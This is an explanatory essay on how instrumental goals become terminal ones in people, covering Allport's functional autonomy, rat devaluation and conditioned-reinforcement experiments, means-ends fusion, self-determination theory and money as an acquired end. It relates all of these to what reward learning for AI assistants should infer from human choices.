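# When human means turn into ends, and what reward learning should target

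## What does it take for a means to become an end?

Philosophers and psychologists divide the things people want into means and ends. A means is something a person wants only because she expects it to lead to something else, and an end is something she wants for its own sake. Artificial intelligence researchers call these instrumental and terminal goals. A means can become an end during a person's life. People take up running to lose weight and later run because they like it, or save for a house and keep saving long after they have bought it. An acquired end is one that a person first wanted only as a means.

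Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may prefer ice cream but think vegetables are good for her. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to show why an AI assistant that learns from Alice's choices has to work out her reasons for them. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

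A third possibility is that Alice started eating vegetables years ago because she thought they were healthy, and has since come to want them for their own sake. She would miss them if she stopped, and her health is no longer part of why she eats them.

Now suppose the assistant finds a supplement that gives Alice all the health benefits of the vegetables. If she eats them only for her health, she can gladly drop them. But if she has come to want them for their own sake, she loses something she cares about when the assistant quietly takes them off the shopping list. An assistant with a long memory is likely to make this mistake, because its records are full of old remarks about vitamins, which are good evidence of why she started eating vegetables but may reveal very little about why she still does.

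The usual philosophical definitions do not quite settle whether this Alice wants vegetables as a means or as an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how a desire and a belief can together give rise to a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is at the bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. Desires "produced or sustained" by such reasoning are instrumental, and the rest are ultimate. Reasoning about health produced Alice's want but no longer sustains it, so on a literal reading her want would stay instrumental forever. But what she stands to lose depends on what sustains the want today, and by that measure the vegetables are now an end.

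The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) called this phenomenon "functional autonomy" and gave everyday examples of it in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*. In one, a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea after becoming a rich banker. In another, a student takes a subject because the college requires it and becomes absorbed in it for life.

### Reward, value and choice

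Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has formal counterparts for these notions. A reward function gives each state of the world a number for what that state is worth in itself. In *On the origin of the reward function*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2026) applies this idea to people and defines an end as any outcome with a nonzero reward, to be sought if positive and avoided if negative. An outcome with zero reward can be a means but not an end.

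Rigoli's example is a fridge with chocolate in it. The fridge has a reward of 0 and the chocolate a reward of 10, and the person believes that opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9. The value function adds up the reward a person can expect from a state onward. For the fridge that comes to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the fridge has a high value and no reward, which is the signature of a good means. Eat the chocolate and the fridge's value drops to 0. (For tasks that never end, Marklund and colleagues count each reward by how far it lies above or below the long-run average, because a plain sum could grow without limit.)

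The same arithmetic applies to Alice. Suppose good health is worth 10 to her and a bowl of ice cream 5. The last row of the table adds a fourth Alice, who wants vegetables both for their own sake and for her health. Such mixed desires are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep.

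| Why Alice eats vegetables | Reward of the vegetables themselves | Expected reward through health | Value now | Value once a supplement supplies the health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has always liked them | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| She thinks them healthy | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 0 |
| She came to want them for themselves | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| She wants them both ways | 4 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 9 | 4 |

Today all four choose vegetables, 9 against 5, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them eat. The Alice who always liked vegetables and the one who came to like them have identical rows and differ only in their histories. Acquiring an end therefore amounts to a change in the reward function over the course of a life. Formal work on the subject, including Marklund and colleagues', mostly treats that function as fixed.

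Reward learning is the attempt to estimate a reward function from what people choose, rate or do, so that engineers can train an AI system on the estimate. In a common form of it, a person looks at two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The reward function is harder to estimate because this choice depends on the person's beliefs as well as their goals. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which two people both want a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as fast as possible. The robot takes one unit of time in one clip and two in the other, but the longer clip leaves it closer to the treasure. A person who thinks the shorter route runs into a dead end will pick the longer clip, while a person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, will pick the shorter one.

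In chess, a player who cares only about winning will still tend to prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner that explains those choices by reward alone will infer that capturing queens is worth something in itself. Marklund and colleagues call this mixing of reward and value "conflation". They prove that, in a simple environment they designed, even slight conflation can lead an agent to the worst possible outcome.

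The player values queens only as a means, and a learner that treats them that way is correct. The same inference can be wrong about Alice. If a designer generalises from queens and teaches the system to discount whatever once served a further goal, the system will discount her vegetables too.

### The devaluation test

The last column of the table suggests that we can tell some of the Alices apart by making the original goal worthless, or cutting its link to the activity, and seeing whether the activity continues. Psychologists call making the goal worthless "outcome devaluation". *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the form that Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a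 drug that causes nausea. They then return the rat to the lever and count the presses.

No food arrives during this last stage, because a rat that tasted the spoiled pellet would immediately learn to stop pressing, and the count would measure that new learning. After moderate training, rats press less if the food has been spoiled than if they still want it, but after very long training they keep pressing even for spoiled food.

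The other option is to cut the link. *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, a chapter in the volume *Intrusive Thinking*, describes a procedure called contingency degradation, which weakens the link between an action and its result by making the result easier to get. The assistant's supplement has much the same effect on Alice, who is now healthy whether or not she eats her greens.

Social psychologists arrived at similar reasoning while asking whether anyone ever helps others for the others' sake. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) treats an ultimate goal as something a person cannot bypass, whereas she loses interest in a mere means if she can get what she wants another way. In its example, Suzie, who loves music, suddenly becomes attentive to Frank, who is plain but well off. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. When her father sends her two tickets,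 she invites John instead, which suggests that her attention to Frank was a means of getting to the concert.

Frank could not have worked this out in the morning, when both explanations fitted everything he saw. For such cases, Batson and Shaw recommend listing the goals that the behaviour might serve, then finding or creating circumstances in which the person can achieve one without the other. Asking the person about her goals is a poor substitute, since people often do not know them.

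Suppose, though, that Suzie had kept courting Frank once she had the tickets. Frank could then have ruled out the concert as her ultimate goal, but not his money. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in an online psychology magazine, similarly concludes that if a student's interest in a course outlasts the exam, only the grade can come off the list of possible ultimate goals. Persistence rules out only the goals that the tester thought of and removed, so it does not establish that the person wants the activity for itself.

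If Alice switches to ice cream once she has the supplement, she may still want vegetables for their own sake. The Alice who wants them both as a means and as an end switches because vegetables are then worth 4 to her and ice cream is worth 5. A test that measures how much she still wants vegetables, for example by what she would give up for them, is better than one that records a single choice.

### What else keeps an activity going

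When a means seems to have become an end, the most obvious alternative explanation is that it still serves another goal that nobody removed. Alice may enjoy the company at the market, or want her friends to see her as a careful eater. Such goals are common in laboratory tasks. Rigoli points out that a volunteer who dutifully follows an experimenter's instructions may not value the task at all, and may simply want to feel capable or to be obliging.

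A subtler version involves what philosophers call a realizer desire, a desire for something that is an instance of a further end rather than a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the example of someone who wants to be tolerant and therefore wants not to shout at a drunk in the street, since holding back is part of being tolerant. If Alice values living with care and sees eating vegetables as a way of doing so, no supplement will replace them, though a different careful habit might.

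Sometimes the original goal never really lost its value. Several experiments trained people to press keys for snacks and then let them eat one snack until they were sick of it. Many kept pressing for that snack, which some researchers took as a sign of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the volunteers had other reasons to press. The volunteers knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned, so they might have been collecting food for later, trying to do well in the study, or pressing out of boredom.

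Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore ran a version with money, in which one of two outcomes changed from a gain to a loss. Of 107 people, 71 clearly reduced their presses of the key that now cost them money. The other 36 adjusted less and rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant. People who had misunderstood the new rules were also more likely to appear habitual. Across the whole group, the effectiveness of the devaluation correlated at 0.32 with the change in behaviour. This correlation is modest and leaves room for other causes, but it is reason enough to distrust any devaluation study that does not check whether the outcome lost its appeal for each participant.

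A person may also fail to notice that anything has changed. Rigoli recounts an experiment by Balleine in which rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. Balleine later fed some of them until they were full and tested them with a lever that delivered no food. They pressed as much as the hungry rats. They had never eaten that food on a full stomach and did not yet know that it would be worth little to them. Once pressing delivered food again, they stopped after a few tries. With people, the experimenter can ask what they expected. De Wit and colleagues disconnected the electrodes that had delivered shocks to one wrist, and afterwards asked volunteers to rate how sure they had been that no shock would follow. Alice may have heard about the supplement and not believe what she heard.

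Habit is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because many researchers define it by the same persistence that might suggest a new motive. A habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the person wants the result. When a well-trained rat keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food, de Wit and colleagues therefore call the pressing a habit. Allport interpreted similar persistence as a new motive. Persistence alone can't show whether an activity is a habit or has become an end.

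Obstacles can help show whether someone wants a thing, because a person who wants it will look for another way to get it when the usual way is blocked. This idea underlies a common philosophical definition of desire, that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The definition is meant to exclude tics and stutters, which people produce without wanting to. If Alice's greengrocer closes, habit is a poor explanation of her shopping if she crosses town to find another, but a good one if she buys whatever the nearest shop has and never remarks on the difference. Even if she crosses town, she may be going to see her friends at the market, so we have to look for hidden goals again.

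Even a compulsion can pass the obstacle test. A person who washes her hands compulsively may go to great trouble to find a tap while wishing she could stop. De Wit and colleagues describe earlier work in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, after extended training, kept responding to avoid a shock that could no longer come, and did so more than healthy volunteers. De Wit and colleagues lean towards explaining this mainly by weak control over action, and less by strong habits.

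Addiction makes the boundary between means and ends even harder to draw. According to one theory Rigoli cites, an advanced addict can want a drug intensely but get little pleasure from it. Rigoli defines an end in terms of wanting rather than liking, so the drug would qualify as an end. That seems right as a description of what motivates the addict, but calling something an end doesn't mean recommending it.

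### Three separate questions

The third Alice raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people really come to want for itself what they once wanted for its results. The second is whether, if they do, the new end deserves the respect that people give to other ends. The third is what a system that learns from her behaviour should do about the change.

Evidence of the kind described above bears on whether a means has become an end, though even that distinction is uncertain. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry for AI safety researchers, notes that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. And no experiment can show that the new end is worth having. Allport's miser, who learned thrift in hard times and still hoards long after they have passed, may have an acquired end as real as the musician's love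 of an instrument, yet many people would honour the musician and pity the miser.

What a learning system should do depends on both answers, and also on factors such as how well it can tell the cases apart and which error is worse for Alice. It could mistake a means for an end and keep her eating vegetables she dislikes when a supplement would do, or mistake an acquired end for a means and remove vegetables she has come to value for their own sake.

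## How can something wanted as a means come to be wanted for itself?

The idea that means can turn into ends is older than experimental psychology. The British associationists, eighteenth- and nineteenth-century philosophers such as David Hartley, thought the mind links things it often encounters together, so something that reliably brings pleasure can come to give pleasure by itself. John Stuart Mill explained the love of money and the love of virtue this way.

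In 1918 the American psychologist Robert Woodworth restated the idea in terms of drives, such as hunger, and mechanisms, the things a person does to satisfy them. Someone who fishes for food digs for bait, mends nets and watches the weather, at first only in order to eat. Woodworth thought that with practice some mechanisms become drives, so the person may want to mend nets whether or not it leads to a meal. In a passage that Allport quotes, Woodworth wrote that the means becomes "an object of interest on its own account".

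Allport built his theory of functional autonomy on this idea. He thought that an adult motive grows out of earlier ones but stops depending on them, much as a grown tree no longer needs its seed. He used this to argue against the leading theories of the 1930s, which traced every adult motive to a few instincts that all people share. William McDougall, for example, derived the collector's enthusiasm, the philanthropist's kindness and the mother's care from a single parental instinct.

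McDougall had already objected to Woodworth that if mechanisms become drives through practice, the skills people have practised most should become their strongest drives, yet people don't feel a growing urge to get dressed. Allport accepted the point and narrowed the claim to skills that a person is still perfecting. A child learning to walk and a novice driver both practise for the sake of the activity itself, but they lose the urge once the skill is automatic. People can stay interested in art and science for life because they never fully master them.

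This explains the musician well but the miser poorly, since a miser presumably has little left to learn about hoarding. Allport also concedes in a footnote that some people enjoy walking or talking for its own sake long after they have mastered it. Unfinished skills therefore can't be the only source of acquired ends, though they may be one of them.

### Allport's cases and the devaluation test

Allport's evidence ranges from mothers to molluscs. In each case below something happened that resembles a devaluation test.

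| Case | What happened to the original goal | What continued | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good workman | Careful work no longer brings security or praise | Careful work, even at a loss | Pride, or fear of shame |
| A reluctant mother | The child will never support her, and neither the neighbours nor the law press her to care for him | Devoted care | An innate attachment that developed late |
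| Factory workers | Management withdrew a special incentive for speed | The faster pace | Habit, or fear of seeming to slack |
| Rats that learned a task while hungry | They have eaten their fill | The task | Habit, or not knowing that food is worth less on a full stomach |
| Rats with a sticky irritant on their ears | The irritation has healed | Frequent scratching, a month after the experiment began | Habit |
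| Rats that learned a long path to a goal | They still want it, but can now take a short path | Taking the long path, for a while | Habit |

The rats in the long-path experiment still wanted what lay at the end, and their persistence with an inefficient route does not show that they had come to want the route itself. In the other cases, the behaviour did continue after the original goal had gone. But nobody checked whether the rats with healed ears wanted to scratch, for instance by making them work for the chance. Allport even counts a mollusc that keeps burrowing in time with the tide for several days after being moved to a laboratory, which would mean that functional autonomy requires very little wanting.

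The mother is the most persuasive case, because almost every motive she began with has disappeared and she now sacrifices a great deal for the child. But her love for the child may come from an inborn tendency that was slow to appear, in which case no means became an end. Allport also describes a type rather than a particular woman, so nobody could look for motives he left off his list.

Allport needed a case in which an animal or a person does something new to get the former means after the original goal has become worthless. An old habit could not explain this, because the situation would have no old response to trigger.

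### How a cue acquires a value

Experiments on conditioned reinforcement come close to this. In the standard version, which Rigoli describes, a hungry rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food, until the light alone makes it salivate. The experimenters then give the rat a lever that switches on the light but delivers no food, and the rat presses it repeatedly. The light, which meant nothing to the rat at the start, is now a conditioned reinforcer because the rat will work for it.

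The most common mathematical description of the first stage is the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α × (R(t) − V(t))

Here V(t) is the value of the light on trial t, R(t) is the reward on that trial, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which the reward exceeds or falls short of what the rat expected. On each trial, the value moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward. Suppose the food is worth 10, α is 0.5 and the light's value starts at 0. After four trials, the experimenters stop delivering food.

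| Trial | Reward | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.38 | −9.38 | 4.69 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.69 | −4.69 | 2.34 |

If food followed the light only half the time, the value would hover around 5 instead of approaching 10.

The rule changes the value only on trials when the light appears. Suppose that after trial 4 someone makes the food disgusting to the rat while the light is off. The stored value stays at 9.38 because the rat hasn't seen the light since. A rat that worked out the light's value from scratch would conclude that the light is now worthless, because the food it leads to is worthless. Psychologists call the stored number a cached value, and it can be badly out of date.

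So the rat may press the lever because it hopes for food, in which case the light is only a means, or because it wants the light for the light's stored value. Spoiling the food should show which reason is correct.

### Working for a cue after the food is spoiled

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran this test in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli recounts it, they showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar dissolved in water. They then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off the sugar. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, and the rats still worked for the cue.

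This is better evidence than anything in Allport. In the older devaluation experiments, the rats kept up a response they had learned while the food was still good, and habit could explain that. Here the rats learned to press for the cue after the sugar had become worthless to them.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, found the same with flavoured sugar pellets. They paired the pellets with sickness until the rats refused to eat them. The rats could then work for either of two cues, one that used to come before the pellets and a control cue that had brought them nothing new. They worked more for the cue that had come before the pellets, so they were not working just to switch on lights and noises. Devaluing the pellets made no significant difference to how much they worked for that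 cue. The experiment had only 11 rats and could easily have missed a moderate effect, but a further group of 12 rats with intact brains showed no effect of devaluation either.

Burke and colleagues also produced a cue that rats wanted purely as a means. They first taught rats that one cue meant, say, grape pellets. They then presented that cue together with a new one and delivered banana pellets, which the rats liked just as much. Since the old cue already predicted equally good food, the new cue added information only about the food's flavour, not about how good it would be. The rats worked for the new cue too, but in a companion experiment they stopped completely when the researchers spoiled the banana pellets.

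In that companion experiment, rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, no longer worked for the cue that told them only about flavour, but they still worked for an ordinary cue. This suggests that wanting a cue for the food it promises and wanting it for its own stored value depend on partly different brain circuits. Rats usually seem to want an ordinary cue for both reasons, like the Alice who wants her vegetables both as a means and for themselves.

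One could object that the rat wants the cue only as a means to the pleasant feeling it brings, and Burke and colleagues do describe the cue as triggering a general emotional state. But the objection applies equally to chocolate, or anything else people enjoy, so it gives no special reason to deny that a cue can become an end.

Food is more like the cue than it might appear, because even hungry animals have to learn that food is worth having. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe young rats that ate too little the first time they went hungry and learned over later meals to eat enough. Other rat pups did not look for food when hungry unless they had eaten while hungry before.

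Rats also differ in how strongly cues attract them. When a lever signals food, some rats go to the lever and others go to the cup where the food will arrive. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports that, in a sample of more than 1,500 rats, all types would work to see the lever, but those drawn to it worked harder. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that, after long training, rats drawn to the lever kept approaching it even when the food had been paired with sickness, while the rest cut back. If people vary as much, the same history of eating vegetables for health could lead one person to want vegetables for their own sake while another still wants them only for health.

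### Longer chains, and how values fade

A cue that has acquired value can pass it on to another cue. In second-order conditioning, experimenters first pair a light with food, then pair a tone with the light without giving any food. Rats start responding to the tone as well. According to Rigoli, if the experimenters then devalue the food, the rats stop responding to the light but keep responding to the tone. The response to the tone, which is further removed from the food, depends less on the food's value.

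A person may save to buy a house, and want the house so that they feel safe. By analogy, the experiment suggests that saving might be more independent of safety than the house is. But the experimenters measured reflex-like responses to the tone. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet devalued the food and then tested whether rats will work for the tone, a test that the claim about ends requires.

This independence also depends on procedure. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, review experiments in which researchers repeatedly presented the light without food until animals stopped responding to it. The animals usually kept responding to the tone, but they tended to stop if the two cues had originally appeared simultaneously instead of one after the other, or if both were of the same kind, such as two coloured lights.

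The order of training matters. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, gave 15 rats the usual second-order training, in which one sound comes to predict sugar pellets and a second sound then comes to predict the first. These rats would press a lever to hear either sound. Another 22 rats got the same training in reverse order, learning the link between the two sounds before either was paired with sugar. These rats went to the food port when they heard the sound that predicted the other, which shows they had learned that it led to sugar, but they would not press a lever to hear it.

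So a rat can know that something leads to food without wanting that thing for itself. In these experiments, rats would work for a cue only if they had encountered it together with something they already valued at the time. If the same holds for people, reading that vegetables are healthy would do little to make them an end for Alice. She would have to eat them and feel better, or at least eat them in circumstances she already enjoyed.

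When a cue keeps appearing with no reward, its value falls, as on trials 5 and 6 in the table, and the rat eventually stops working for it. Psychologists call this extinction. It makes Allport's cases hard to explain by conditioned reinforcement alone, because the sailor's longing for the sea grew stronger over the years without any wages to reinforce it.

Rigoli offers two tentative replies. First, extinction may only hide a value. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one cage often starts again in a different cage, and sometimes the response returns by itself after a delay. We don't yet know whether the same is true of things that animals work for. Second, in surveys that follow people over time, most acquire their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them, so values may be harder to lose later in life. A third possibility is that most lasting ends keep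 getting some support. The musician hears applause and enjoys getting better, and the sailor has pleasant memories. If so, many acquired ends are less autonomous than Allport thought, although the source of their support may have changed completely.

### A shortcut for planning

Rigoli suggests that evolution produced animals that work for a light, even when the food it signals makes them sick, because caring about cues makes planning easier. A task with ten steps and three choices at each step has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. A planner that treats a promising halfway point as the goal has only 3⁵, or 243, sequences to search before that point and another 243 after it. Computer scientists divide problems into subgoals for the same reason.

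On this account, the brain stores a value for things that usually lead to something good, then plans as if they were good in themselves. Rigoli's example is money, which is useful almost everywhere, so a person can pursue it without working out what it will buy. But someone who plans this way no longer notices when the thing stops being useful.

Rigoli proposes that, in reinforcement learning terms, a cached value enters the reward function. Rigoli considers the objection that this is impossible by definition, because the reward function is supposed to contain only what things are worth in themselves. The reply is that anyone who allows the reward function to be learned must let values enter it from somewhere, and that the rats with the spoiled sugar did treat the cue as valuable in itself.

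I find it hard to see how the rats could settle this.

Animals that press a lever for a cue may have acquired a new end, or they may be acting on an out-of-date estimate of what the cue is good for. They would press the lever either way. The analogy with subgoals doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a computer program that pursues a subgoal is still using it as a means. The two are easier to tell apart in people. A person who learns that her estimate is wrong may drop the activity with relief, or she may find that she still wants it.

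Rigoli acknowledges that much remains untested. The biggest gap is in explaining abstract values, such as generosity, humility or respect for tradition. Conditioned reinforcement explains how a rat comes to want a particular light or sound, but nobody has shown that it can make a person value humility. Rigoli imagines someone who wins approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents. She comes to value each of these, and her brain then infers that they all express respect for tradition, which she then pursues in new situations. This is a reasonable guess, but no experiment supports it.

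Even for concrete things, the evidence about people is weaker than Rigoli sometimes suggests. Rigoli writes that it convincingly shows humans treating acquired incentives as ends, but the experiments that devalued the reward and then offered the cue used rats. Longer training makes lever pressing more resistant to devaluation, but nobody knows whether it does the same for a conditioned reinforcer. The answer would matter for Alice, who has been eating vegetables for years.

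### When doing the activity feels like reaching the goal

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* that an activity becomes its own end when a person perceives it and its goal as one thing. They call this means-ends fusion. For example, someone strolling in a park would find it strange to be asked what the stroll is for, but someone crossing the park to get to work could answer at once. Fusion is a matter of degree, and most activities are partly fused with their goals.

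Kruglanski and colleagues name four conditions that strengthen fusion: the activity and the goal often occur together, each is uniquely tied to the other, they resemble each other, and the goal is reached soon after the activity. As fusion grows, people should engage more in the activity and, while doing it, feel some of what they feel when they reach the goal.

Fishbach and Woolley (2022) review the evidence in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*. In one of their own experiments on timing, they paid people to read an excerpt from a book and told some that a bonus would come immediately and others that it would come in a month. Those who expected the bonus immediately enjoyed the excerpt more and were more likely to keep reading in their free time. This is surprising if one expects payment to reduce enjoyment.

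On the fusion account, an activity is tied more closely to a purpose when it serves only that purpose. The evidence cited for this includes a 1973 experiment in which Lepper, Greene and Nisbett offered children an award with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Children who had received the award later drew much less when they no longer expected one. The fusion account's explanation is that the award gave drawing a second purpose, which weakened its tie to the first, self-expression. In another experiment, children aged three to five ate fewer carrots or crackers after hearing that these would help them learn to read or count.

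The evidence for the other two conditions is thinner. Pigeons that peck for food become visibly excited while pecking, which Fishbach and Woolley take as a sign that repeated pairing has made pecking valuable, but the birds may just be excited about the food. For resemblance, they cite people who preferred to receive CDs for rating songs and DVDs for rating films. This shows that people like rewards that match the task, but it is weak evidence that rating songs became an end.

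Many of these experiments measure whether people carry on after the session ends and they have been paid. This is close to a devaluation test, since the payment can no longer motivate them. But in some of the experiments the extra task was to finish a story or find the last difference between two pictures, which people may do out of curiosity. Fishbach and Woolley also found that people who enjoyed working on their New Year's resolutions were more likely to be keeping them two months later, while how important people considered their resolutions made no reliable difference. Enjoyment helps people persist, but these findings do not show how they came to enjoy the activity.

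Fusion and functional autonomy are easily confused, but they predict different things when the original goal goes away. In Allport's functional autonomy, the activity is no longer tied to the goal, so losing the goal should make no difference. In fusion, the two are tied so closely that the person no longer notices the tie, so losing the goal should make the activity less enjoyable. Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a company softball game where employees used to relax and see their colleagues. They expect people to enjoy the game less once it stops being relaxing, even if the colleagues still come.

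Alice's supplement would make a good test because it gives her a second way to be healthy, so vegetables are no longer uniquely tied to health. On the fusion account, she should gradually enjoy vegetables less, but if Allport is right, she should enjoy them as much as before. No experiment in Fishbach and Woolley's review follows people long enough after such a change to show which happens.

### Making a goal one's own

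Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory offers a different account of how people take on new motives. In *Brick by Brick* (2019), they explain that the theory began with a narrow focus on intrinsic motivation and later grew to cover extrinsic motivation. The expanded theory includes internalisation, the process by which a person adopts a motive that first came from outside.

Internalisation has several stages. Alice might start eating vegetables because her doctor nags her (external regulation). Later she eats them because she would feel guilty if she didn't (introjection). Later still she decides that her health matters to her (identification), and finally eating well becomes part of how she sees herself (integration). By this point nobody has to push her, but self-determination theorists still call her motivation extrinsic, because she eats the vegetables for a reason other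 than the eating itself. It would be intrinsic only if she found eating them interesting or enjoyable.

Internalisation may therefore change why Alice values her health while the vegetables remain a means to it. She used to care about her health to please the doctor, and now she cares about it for itself, so health has become an acquired end. The vegetables may still matter to her only for their effect on her health, in which case she can switch to the supplement without regret. But if eating well has become part of who she is, the supplement may leave her with a sense of loss, even though she never much liked the taste of vegetables.

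Fishbach and Woolley think that both theories define an intrinsically motivated activity as one that is its own end, but differ on what makes it so. Self-determination theorists emphasise what the activity offers, above all the satisfaction of three inborn needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Fishbach and Woolley hold that any goal can make an activity intrinsically motivated if the person perceives the two as fused. Their example is a gambler who pursues money, the standard extrinsic reward, but for whom winning it is inseparable from the thrill of rolling the dice. Conversely, a person who gets vaccinated before a trip abroad is acting out of curiosity about the world, but the injection is plainly a means.

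The vaccination example shows that a worthy or inborn goal does not make every step towards it an end. They also describe an employee who is so absorbed in working towards a bonus that the work probably feels like an end in itself. This example is less convincing, because people can feel absorbed in an activity without wanting it for itself. If the company cancelled the bonus, the employee might well lose interest immediately. By the devaluation test, the work would then have been a means that the employee happened to enjoy.

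Self-determination theory can class a motive as "extrinsic" even when the person wants the thing for itself, so the term does not always mean "wanted only as a means". Allport's workman may sand the back of a drawer that nobody will ever see because he believes in good work, even though he gets no pleasure from it. A self-determination theorist could call this well-integrated extrinsic motivation, but if the workman would go on doing it without pay, praise or enjoyment, then good work is one of his ends. A questionnaire only about interest and fun will miss people like him, because someone can value an activity without enjoying it.

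### Taking over other people's ends

People also acquire ends by watching others. In one form of this, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, a person infers what someone else wants and comes to want it too. Unlike conditioned reinforcement, this does not require the observer to see the thing paired with a reward.

It is hard to show that someone has taken over another person's preferences, because people copy each other for many reasons. A child who takes up a friend's game may only want to be close to the friend. In one experiment that Rigoli discusses, volunteers made choices about money on behalf of a partner, learned after each choice what the partner would have preferred, and later shifted their own choices towards the partner's. They may have taken over the partner's preferences, but they may also have chosen that way because they found the partner's approval rewarding.

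According to Rigoli, the best evidence so far is a study of children aged three to five. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) also rely on it in *Cultural Incentive Learning*. The children first earned a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to get them. When they worked for discs again, their performance improved. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end, since the children had never seen them lead to anything else.

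That conclusion seems too strong. A child who sees others being handed discs could reasonably suspect that the discs are good for something, or could want what the others have. To rule out these explanations, the experimenters would have had to show the children that the discs couldn't be exchanged for anything and wouldn't raise their standing with their peers, and then see whether the children still worked for them.

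If imitative incentive learning is real, it is a second way for means to become ends, this time between people. A girl who watches her father save every spare coin may conclude that he loves saving, when he is saving for an operation. If she adopts this supposed end, she will want saving for itself, though he wanted it only as a means. She makes the same mistake as the learner that watches chess players and infers that they value capturing queens, but her mistake also gives her a new want.

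Rigoli and Lennon extend the idea to whole societies. They suggest that when living conditions change, people develop new values through direct experience of reward and punishment, while imitating others preserves old values and keeps the change from being too abrupt. In their example, a medieval French serf might have come to value obedience both because the local lord punished defiance and because the other serfs obeyed. This is a hypothesis, and they invented the serf's values for the example.

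In ordinary life these processes are usually mixed together. Rigoli gives the example of John, who wants to play basketball. He may want to because people have praised him for playing, or because all his friends want to play, and Rigoli thinks it is probably impossible to know for sure which.

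## Do people want money for its own sake?

Nobody is born wanting money, so it is a good candidate for an acquired end. It has existed for only about 3,000 years. The psychologists Lea and Webley, in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), consider that too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it. Children learn to want money, presumably because of what it buys. Mill thought that some people then come to love it for its own sake, and Allport's miser seems to be one of them.

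People want money a great deal, but the strength of that desire does not show whether money is a means or an end. Lea and Webley describe a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds on their own, about 75 with strong urging, which in some cases included hypnosis, and 110 when the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill as a prize for beating their record. The patients may have been thinking of what the five dollars would buy.

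### Money as a tool and money as a drug

Lea and Webley compare two theories of why people want money. On the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things, and only as much as they want those things. Someone who flaunts her wealth to impress the neighbours is also using money as a tool, to gain status, even if she never spends it.

According to the drug theory, money also triggers responses that evolved for something else. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but does not nourish, and male grayling butterflies chase cardboard discs as if they were females. Lea and Webley suggest that money triggers two human instincts in a similar way, one for trading and one for playing with small objects. They think money is both a tool and a drug.

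The word "drug" is a metaphor here. The theory requires only that money sometimes motivates people without serving the biological purpose behind the motive, not that anyone is addicted to money. If that is right, money can be an end in the way that sweetness is an end for someone who puts saccharin in her tea.

Lea and Webley list many facts that they think a pure tool theory cannot explain. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. People in Britain remembered pre-decimal coins as larger than their decimal equivalents, which were the same size but worth less after a decade of inflation. People also show what economists call money illusion. They respond to the number printed on their money as well as to what it will buy, so a pay rise smaller than inflation can feel like a gain. And people avoid using money in some situations where a perfect tool would be welcome.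 Young adults in Britain thought it inappropriate to give their mothers money as a present, although a mother could use it to buy exactly what she wanted. A book token is often more acceptable, even though it can be spent on fewer things.

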